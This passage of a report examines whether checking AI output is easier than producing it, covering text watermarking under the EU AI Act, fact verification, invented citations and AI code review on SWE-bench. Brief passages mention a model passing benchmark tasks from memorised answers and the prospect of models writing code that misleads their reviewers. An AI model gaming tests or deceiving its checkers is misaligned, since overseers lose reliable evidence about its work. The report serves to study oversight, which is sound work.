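By a rough calculation, halving the share of free choices quadruples the length of text needed to reach the same z. Suppose 80% of the model's free choices are green, while words it had to use are green half the time. If all 200 tokens are free choices, about 160 are green and z is 8.5. If half are free, about 130 are green and z is 4.24, as in the example above. If only a quarter are free, z falls to 2.1, and the detector needs 800 tokens to get back to 4.24.

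### A tournament between candidate words

Raising the scores of green words slightly changes what the model writes. Suppose it would normally choose "overcast" 90% of the time and "grey" 10%. With the boost used in the OPT-1.3B test, it would choose "overcast" about 83% of the time and "grey" about 17%, averaged over the possible splits of the vocabulary.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that avoids this. In the paper's example, the software draws eight candidates for the next word according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. The key and the last four tokens determine three scores of 0 or 1 for each word. The software pairs the candidates and keeps the word with the higher first score from each pair, breaking ties at random. It repeats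 this with the four winners on the second score and the last two on the third, then adds the remaining word to the text.

A single round with two candidates shows why the probabilities stay the same. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, half of the draws contain one of each, and the rest contain two copies of the same word. When the key favours "overcast", that word wins every mixed pair and appears 75% of the time. When the key favours "grey", "overcast" appears 25% of the time. The two cases are equally common, so "overcast" still appears half the time on average.

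The detector uses the key to recompute the score of each word in a text, then averages the scores. Words written without the key should average 0.5. In the one-round example, the chosen word has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases, and this small excess becomes easier to detect in a longer text. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, although later rounds add less because fewer different words remain in the competition.

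Google tested the method on live traffic to its Gemini chatbot. Across about 20 million responses, the share of positive ratings differed by 0.01 percentage points between marked and unmarked text, which was well within chance. In a test on 3,000 questions, people comparing marked and unmarked answers side by side showed no significant preference. This is good evidence that users don't notice the mark, though it doesn't rule out a subtle effect on specialised work.

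The method also avoids the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues derived from the distance between human and machine text, because marked text and human text can be far apart for someone with the key, even if the model imitates people perfectly. In SynthID-Text's usual configuration, a single marked response still looks just like an unmarked one to someone without the key.

### Marking becomes a legal duty

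Until recently, companies could choose whether to mark text. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 2 December for systems on the market before August. It also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty does not cover source code, very short strings or standard editing.

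The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, which signed it in July, counted about 190 signatories. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the experts who drafted the code discussed with major providers how short a text could be before marking harmed its quality, and settled on a minimum of 200 tokens.

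Anthropic announced in August that its new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, and it applies the watermark worldwide. The watermark can act only where the model has a choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark has nothing to act on. Short texts give the detector few choices to test. Code usually has to be exact, so most of the watermarking in a program is likely to be in places like its comments.

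Proofreading leaves little room for a mark because nearly all the words are the writer's own. *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (Stan, 2026) criticised Anthropic for marking grammar corrections that the law exempts. The software applies the mark whenever Claude writes, but Anthropic says a handful of corrections may be too few for the detector to find the mark. When Claude translates, however, it chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in French and has Claude translate it will submit marked text, even though the ideas are all hers.

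By November, Anthropic had extended marking to several older models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations.

OpenAI has published less encouraging figures for its own watermark. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector finds the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, and in 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

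An 80% detection rate is lower than the best style-based detectors have achieved on ordinary chatbot text. Pangram, for example, did better in Epoch AI's test, but on passages of about 500 words. A watermark should be much easier to detect in longer passages. If the evidence grows with length as it does in the green-list test, OpenAI's detector would catch about 99% of unedited passages four times as long, even at a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

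Watermarks have a clearer advantage when a model imitates someone's style. Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models got past Pangram because their style had changed. That change wouldn't by itself hide a watermark, if the company running the fine-tuned model had watermarking switched on and the model still had enough freedom in choosing words.

### Looking for a mark without the key

Without the key, it is hard even to show that a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, looked for one in Claude by asking it to copy a phrase and some digits and then choose one of four fruits. If the watermark depends on the preceding text, changing the digits should change which fruit Claude tends to choose.

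A published version of this test detected a watermark that Desyatirikov had put on a small open model. It didn't detect one on Claude Fable 5.1 in any of ten set-ups, though Anthropic says that model is marked. Experiments on the open model suggested a possible reason. SynthID-Text doesn't mark a word if the short sequence of words just before it has already appeared in the response. If the software also checks the user's prompt for that sequence, it won't mark the choice that the test measures. Whether Claude's software does this is not public.

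In a redesigned test, Fable's choices did shift with the digits, by 0.57, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that Anthropic hadn't yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others. This broke a rule that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the official result was inconclusive. An unmarked open model had also shown a shift of 0.59 in a similar test. Anthropic later marked the other two Claude models, and one of them then showed a shift like Fable's without refusing any requests, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation.

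The redesigned test used almost 5,000 of Fable's responses and was still inconclusive. With the watermark key, a few hundred words of ordinary prose may be enough.

### What depends on the producer

It is hard to tell from the words alone whether Claude wrote a passage, but it can become easy once the producer supplies a witness, such as a watermark key. The key helps verify where a text came from in roughly the way a proposed solution helps verify that a 3-SAT puzzle can be solved, or a formal proof helps verify a theorem, although the key gives only statistical evidence.

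A company could also store everything its models write and search the archive for a match. The match would serve as a different witness, the original that machine-written text normally lacks. Dathathri and colleagues mention this option but note that storing every conversation raises privacy problems.

The cooperation has to come from the company, since its software picks the words. This helps oversight because the mark doesn't depend on the model being honest. But outsiders have to trust the company. Unlike with a cryptographic signature, anyone with the secret needed to check for one of these marks could also forge it, so the company can't safely publish the secret. A university that wants to check an essay for Claude's mark therefore has to use Anthropic's detector and accept its result.

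Watermarks may weaken as models improve, though not because the models imitate human writing better. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that RLHF can narrow a model's choices. Both leave fewer word choices in which to embed a watermark. The drop from 98.4% for OPT-1.3B to 80% for OpenAI's watermark fits this pattern, but the methods and texts differed too much to show a trend.

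Even a reliable watermark can only give evidence that a model was involved, because human writing has no equivalent mark. A mark suggests that Claude processed the text at some point, though forgery is possible and the mark doesn't show how much of the work was Claude's. A missing mark doesn't establish who or what wrote the text, because the passage may be too short, someone may have edited it, or it may come from a model without a watermark. Light editing usually leaves some of the pattern, according to Anthropic, but a rewrite that replaces every word removes it.

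Each key also detects text from only one provider. Ruling out ten companies' models would take ten tests, and the false positives would add up, as they did with Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 classifiers.

Some models will have no watermark, because anyone who downloads an open model controls the software that picks its words. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that marking is difficult to enforce there. People who want to hide their use of AI have the most reason to choose such a model. If a lecturer receives an unmarked essay, telling whether a machine wrote it is as hard as it was before watermarks.

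## Is checking a fact easier than stating it?

A lecturer who can't tell who wrote an essay can still check whether its claims are true. Their truth doesn't depend on the author, and there is often evidence outside the text. How easy this is depends on whether the lecturer can look things up or has to rely on memory.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

A language model generates a fact when it answers "What is the capital of France?" and verifies one when it answers "Is Paris the capital of France?" In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how models acquire these two abilities. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, because it is nearly impossible to work out how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact and trained eight open models on them,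 a small and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. The training text contained no questions.

In every model family, the models could recognise a cure before they could name it. With more training, the gap between the two abilities usually closed as both approached their ceiling, though the smaller Phi model kept a gap throughout. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models soon lost most of their ability to state the invented facts but kept more of their ability to recognise them.

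The last experiment had the opposite result. The researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and retrained the models. The models then stated the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The training data never marked the old answer as wrong, and real updates often don't either. A model in this state might correctly name a country's new prime minister but also confirm that the previous one is still in office. It would check more accurately if it produced its own answer without considering the proposed one, then compared the two.

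The researchers then tested commercial models from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, and found three regimes. Where the models had probably seen too little data, they could neither state nor verify the facts. With more data they could verify facts they couldn't state, and with plenty they could do both. The models reached the third regime for share prices, which many sources repeat, at earlier years than for basketball scores, and they never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

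For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 stated the correct score 50% of the time. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an average accuracy of 84%. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores, so comparing 84% with 50% exaggerates the gap. On a scale where guessing gets 0 and perfect accuracy gets 100, 84% becomes 68.

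The gap between checking and stating a fact in this study is therefore a stage in learning, and it appears for more obscure facts as models learn more. It closes when a model learns to state the facts it could already check. This is no problem for an overseer, since a model that can state a fact can usually check it too. But there is also no gap in the first regime, where the model can do neither, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to whether the check should be trusted.

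More reasoning didn't help much either, presumably because a model can't work out a score it never learned. Asking a second model helps less than it might seem to. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each over 90% accurate on share prices, but they were wrong about the same prices more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from two others. A computational gap, as in 3-SAT, exists when finding a solution takes more work than testing it. An aesthetic gap exists when someone can recognise great writing but can't produce it, and there is no objective measure of who is right. Evidence about one gap doesn't carry over to the others. For example, more computation can solve a puzzle but can't recover a forgotten basketball score. Detecting machine-written text doesn't fit any of the three very well, because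 the question has a definite answer that memory and calculation may not reveal.

### A mathematical link between the two abilities

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a base model is bad at telling valid statements from errors, it must also generate errors. They divide plausible statements into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. The model learns only from valid statements. Its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the probability that it generates an error.

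The researchers then use the same model as a checker. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The checker calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

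$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the checker calls valid and their total probability in the training distribution. Training a model to predict text should make $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could predict better by raising or lowering the probability of all those statements together.

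For statements about people's birthdays, for example, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is about 0.003. If the checker misjudges 20% of the test statements and $\delta$ is 0.01, the model's error rate is at least 0.40 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 39%.

The proof treats the checker's two kinds of mistake separately. If the checker passes an error, the model gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it generates the error more often than a random choice among the errors would. If the checker rejects valid statements, calibration means that the model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid statements among them have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must fall on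 errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality, with a factor of two because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

The factor of two mostly puts the two abilities on the same scale, and doesn't mean that generating is twice as hard as verifying. Someone who knows nothing about a birthday, for example, will get half of the valid-or-not questions wrong and will almost always name the wrong date. The result also holds in only one direction, so a model could be good at this test and still generate many errors. The checker is the model's own probabilities, tested on random errors, so the theorem doesn't cover errors that someone has chosen to be convincing, or a separate checker with access to sources.

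Some errors are hard to avoid. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model has to have seen the date. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of training examples whose fact appears only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new to the model, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

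A model can still avoid false statements after post-training. One that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, although it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Companies could teach models to answer only when fairly sure, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing raises a model's score. The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

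### Checking against sources

A checker who can search isn't limited to what they remember. The automated fact-checkers of 2024 typically split a text into small claims, searched the web for each and judged it from short extracts. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested four such tools on claims from long AI-written research reports. Even when run on GPT-4.1, a newer model, the tools correctly judged whether a claim had support only 53% to 59% of the time. The evidence was often spread across a whole document, and the tools tended to reject a claim when they couldn't find a matching extract.

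The researchers' own tool reads the documents and asks follow-up questions about the details. It was 83% accurate with GPT-4.1, and cost $1.16 per claim, and 87% accurate with GPT-5. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered the accuracy to 76%. These accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because experts had revised the answer key after reading this tool's arguments.

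The experts needed the help, even though they had PhD-level training and each judged reports on questions they had proposed in their own field. The claims included 143 with known answers, and the researchers had planted errors in 120 of these. The experts judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly, whereas rejecting every claim unread would have scored 84%. They got 56 wrong, and only 23 of the claims were sound, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors, or more than a quarter.

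The experts did much better as auditors. In three further rounds, they read an AI checker's verdict and evidence wherever it disagreed with the current answer, and decided which case was stronger. Their accuracy rose to 80%, then 85% and finally 91%. Some of this gain may have come from looking at the same claims again. The experts didn't simply defer to the AI. In the first of these rounds, they kept the right answer on 19 of the 23 claims where they had been right and the AI was wrong. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the AI had got wrong.

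This supports Leike's proposal to give overseers an AI assistant, at least for assistants whose mistakes differ from the overseer's. But building the full collection of 944 claims took over 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim.

Ordinary readers benefit from help too. *CANDY* (2025) reports that in an experiment with Chinese misinformation, one group's unaided accuracy ranged from 58% to 73%, depending on their education. It rose to 69% to 86% with web search, and to 81% to 88% with search and a language model. The readers who were least accurate without help improved the most.

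How much a search helps depends on what it finds. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models, most from 2024 and early 2025, to reproduce verdicts by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". On a measure where 1 is perfect, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory. Web search helped only moderately, although PolitiFact's articles were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of those articles, GPT-4o scored 0.90.

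Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, though, so the model mostly had to find the right summary and copy the answer. That is useful when a politician repeats an old falsehood, but it doesn't show that models can judge a claim nobody has checked before.

People disagree about the right verdict on many political claims. For *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected almost 1.7 million requests from users of the social network X asking two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, to check a claim. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. But the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so no checker could have agreed with all of them. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, instead of through X, did about as well as the humans.

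### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

Looking up a birthday takes about as long whether you want to state it or check it. A citation makes checking easier because the writer has already done the searching. But it is a weaker witness than a solution to a 3-SAT puzzle, because the source has to exist, support the claim, and be right.

Checking whether a source exists should be easy. Anyone can look up a legal case for free in a database of more than 18 million citations, and opposing lawyers have good reason to do so. Still, in 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Since then, courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI made up, as Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Licensed lawyers were responsible in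 over 800 of them.

Scientists have the same problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 million references with large databases of publications. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references since chatbots became common. They estimate that papers in four large collections contained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Moderators at arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, let through an estimated 79% of the invented references in submissions. In a sample of biology preprints, 85% of the invented references remained in the published journal versions.

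Peer reviewers have also missed invented citations. The detector company GPTZero found 100 of them in 53 of the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, and according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), three to five reviewers had read each paper. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports checking a paper's whole reference list for about four cents. The reviewers probably missed the invented citations because they didn't check the references, even though checking is easy.

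Conferences have started to do this. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, said in its *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References* that it had found citations to non-existent work in over 100 papers already accepted for 2026. Software flagged the references, people confirmed that they didn't exist, and the conference rejected the papers.

Human checking matters because the software raises many false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a search of computing-education papers that produced 464 suspicious references. The researchers could confirm only 30 as inventions, though they were deliberately cautious. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the ICLR conference also reported a significant false positive rate for its checker. In *Hallucination Detector* (2026), another tool flagged 94 of the 100 invented references that GPTZero's software had already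 found, which may therefore be easier to catch than most. The test contained no genuine references, so it gives no false positive rate.

Even the count of affected papers depends on the checker. GPTZero found at least one fabrication in about 1% of the NeurIPS papers it scanned, but Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely fabrications in roughly 5%. One reason may be that GPTZero's staff confirmed each case by hand.

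It is much harder to check whether a real source supports the claim. When AI agents answered biomedical research questions for *OpenBioRQ* (2026), nearly all the papers they cited existed. But one judge model marked 10.6% of the real citations as not supporting the claim, and another marked 15.9%. Both judges were given only titles and abstracts, so they may have rejected some claims that the full paper supports.

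In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), different programs checked the same texts and flagged from about 3% to 18% of the citations as unsupported. The strictest programs were often wrong, since they marked only a quarter of the citations known to be sound as supported. The programs mostly agreed about which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation, another marked it as supported 60% to 80% of the time.

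A Delaware case shows how an error can get past a quick check. The defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd* complained that a brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). The other side admitted using AI and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases had decided. A database lookup would not have caught these errors, because the cases were real.

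This kind of error will probably make up a growing share of the total. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they suggested, whereas the agents in *OpenBioRQ* invented very few. The tasks differed, so these figures don't measure a trend. But a model that can search has little need to invent a paper, and it can still misread one. Hicks mentions recent tests in which even the strongest models wrote briefs that relied on overturned decisions or gave up points their client could have won. Spotting an overturned decision requires a specialised database, and spotting a needless concession requires a lawyer who knows the case. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes, but the average mistake may become harder to find.

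### Is a falsehood cheaper to make than to refute?

A common objection to the idea that checking is easier is that anyone can make up a false claim in seconds, while refuting it may take hours. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for AI in *VEX-Bench*. They had seven models write false or misleading news articles, then gave the articles to a fact-checking agent that could search the web. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because Grok's articles cost so little to write.

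About two thirds of the checking cost was a fee of 2.5 cents per web search. Without that fee, checking would have cost a little over four times as much as writing. These figures don't measure whether the agent reached the right verdict. To settle some of the claims that articles attributed to real institutions, the agent would have needed an expert or private data, however many web searches it ran.

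For oversight, the relevant comparison is between checking an article and producing a true one, which requires research that a fabricator skips. Checking can take less work than honest reporting and still take far more than making something up, so the objection is right about the work involved but concerns a different comparison. Leike's supplement market has the same problem.

An overseer can't ignore the easy falsehoods, though, because they take up the time available for checking. On X, volunteers can attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) follows 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Volunteers had written no note for 84% of them, and only 968 posts, or 3%, displayed one. Those notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which usually answered within about a minute. Automated checking removes most of the delay,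 but Grok's answers on X agreed with human fact-checkers only 54.5% of the time.

Checkers benefit most from not always having to refute a claim. ACL only had to show that the papers it rejected cited work that didn't exist, not that the papers were wrong. A rule like this shifts the burden to the writer, who has to supply real sources or lose the publication, and enforcing it costs four cents a paper. Requiring every claim to be true costs much more to enforce. At *DeepFact*'s price of $1.16 per claim, checking a paper with 100 claims would cost $116, and the tool would probably misjudge about 17 of them.

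## Is reviewing code easier than writing it?

Unlike a text detector, a code reviewer can run the thing being checked and see what happens. Reviewers can also read the code, or try to prove mathematically that it meets a specification. Tests are easy to run but cover only the cases somebody thought of. Reading can reveal problems that nobody wrote a test for, but it is slow. A proof covers every case, provided that someone has stated exactly what the program should do.

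### What passing the tests means

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct result. A computer can run thousands of tests in minutes, but inputs that nobody chose go unchecked. For example, a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year will pass any test that uses years from 1901 to 2099, but give the wrong answer for 2100. Testing also requires running the code, which Leike considered unsafe if the code might contain an attack.

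Good evidence about what tests miss comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The rest already pass, and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else.

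In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR (2026) compared these tests with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict and inconsistent maintainers can be.

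The adjustment matters a lot because when METR gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had merged, they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get 50%. Expert code review seems to be about as noisy as peer review at NeurIPS.

Some patches were rejected for poor code quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. Others broke something else in the project or didn't fix the reported bug, and these are false acceptances in the full sense.

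How capable a model looks depends heavily on the checker. Judged by the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but the task length fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work. It was the newest model in the study, and today's models may do better. The models had only one attempt at each patch, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

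METR found weak evidence that the gap between tests and maintainers was growing by about 10 percentage points a year. The trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

Researchers have tried to make the tests stricter. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark ran only the test files that the original human fix had changed, so a patch could pass even if it failed the project's other tests. The researchers also built a tool that writes new tests to show where an AI patch behaves differently from the human one. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a more aggressive method, which creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests and then adds tests to reject them. This should close many gaps, but only for the kinds of mistake that the method can generate.

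### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also be too strict. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had often failed. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that OpenAI had selected in 2024. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%), or about one in six of all 500.

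In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the solution. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't specify.

METR's results seem to conflict with this. Its maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports, and found only one report where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample was small and not random. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be bad for some other reason, so tests can be flawed more often than they reject good patches.

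Some models passed tests that they shouldn't have been able to pass, which is evidence that they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, its reasoning showed that it had memorized a required parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In eight months, the best models had gone from passing 23.3% of the tasks to passing 80.3%. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above about 70%, so models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the total. One explanation is that some tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass.

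AI reviewers were less likely than people to notice this flaw. Engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found it in 4.1%. A missing test is probably harder to notice than an unfair one.

Checking whether tests are any good takes much more work than running them. To choose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates, and about a sixth of the chosen tasks still turned out to be flawed.

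### Training a model to find bugs

Reading code doesn't depend on having good tests, but it takes skilled people a lot of time. In 2024, a team that Leike managed at OpenAI tried to hand some of this work to CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they trained to comment on the faults in a program (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

The researchers needed to know which bugs their AI critic should find, so they paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors could test their bugs on an existing critic, and were supposed to keep a bug only if that critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

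In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that a path to a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir-private", would also pass. This flaw is easy to recognise once someone has pointed it out, as Christiano expected of such flaws. In the same review, CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task didn't require anything more.

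The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who compared reviews without knowing who had written them preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs and more than 80% of the time on planted ones. CriticGPT also caught far more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues note that one could surely find people who do better than these contractors.

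CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did, and the researchers described its rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints as "still quite high". Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read its criticism judged the answer substantially worse than "flawless" in 24% of cases. When a second person rated "flawless" answers again without the criticism, they scored them that low only 6% of the time. So CriticGPT was finding real errors that people had missed, though most of its criticisms didn't lead to a much lower rating.

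The critic did not significantly help contractors with hard competition problems. The contractors saw one working and one failing solution, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running either. The researchers suspected the critic failed to help because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution, whereas the critic wrote only one review. If they were right, a checker's advantage can disappear when the producer gets much more computing time.

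### Which bugs are worth reporting

CriticGPT reviewed short programs, and OpenAI later built a reviewer for real projects (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). It can search a whole project and run its code, instead of seeing only the lines that changed. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

The researchers deliberately let their reviewer miss some bugs so that its comments would be more reliable. They expected engineers to stop using a reviewer that wasted their time. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

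$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{human verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct comment would save, $C_{\text{human verification}}$ is the cost of checking the comment, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the extra damage if it is wrong. Suppose an engineer takes 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 5. If the bug would take an hour to deal with later, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If the bug would take only 12 minutes, the chance has to be at least 88%.

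This balance makes sense for convenience, but an overseer worried about rare disasters would want a very different one. The formula allows for that, since a large enough $C_{\text{saved}}$ justifies reporting even unlikely problems, but the engineer then has to read all the reports. OpenAI uses more sensitive checkers when training its models, because no engineer has to read their false alarms.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written by itself. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. These percentages are only a rough guide to accuracy, because an author can ignore a correct comment if the problem is minor, or follow a mistaken one if it sounds right. The percentages also leave out bugs the reviewer missed, and there may well have been some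 in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that got no comment.

Trębacz and colleagues did test for missed problems, using ones that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious ones, even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. This is direct evidence that checking code can take less computation than writing it. A reviewer only needs to find one way a change fails, while the writer has to get the whole change right. But the test couldn't include bugs that the earlier reviewer had overlooked, and the two reviewers may well overlook the same kinds.

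The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. So far, the researchers have found the reviewer similarly effective on Codex's code and people's code. But when they gave it less computation, its performance fell faster on Codex's code. Whether a model can learn to write code that misleads its judges is a separate problem, which depends on how developers train it.

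### More code than people can read

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Working at the speed of the human reviewers in the CriticGPT study, more than 10,000 people would need eight hours a day to review that many. That may be an underestimate, because the programs in the study were typically no longer than a page. Maintainers who know their project well could presumably work faster, but nobody is likely to hire thousands of them.

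In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz used the term "oh no zone" for the situation where AI produces code faster than people can verify it. Anthropic's forecast that human review will become the bottleneck is about the same problem.

Automated review makes the workload manageable by selecting what people look at. An engineer who reads only the comments has to trust the automated reviewer about everything else. Trębacz and colleagues consider this a serious risk because a team may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. But they saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, which suggests that the reviewer was removing real faults and not just shifting work elsewhere.

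### Rebuilding old games

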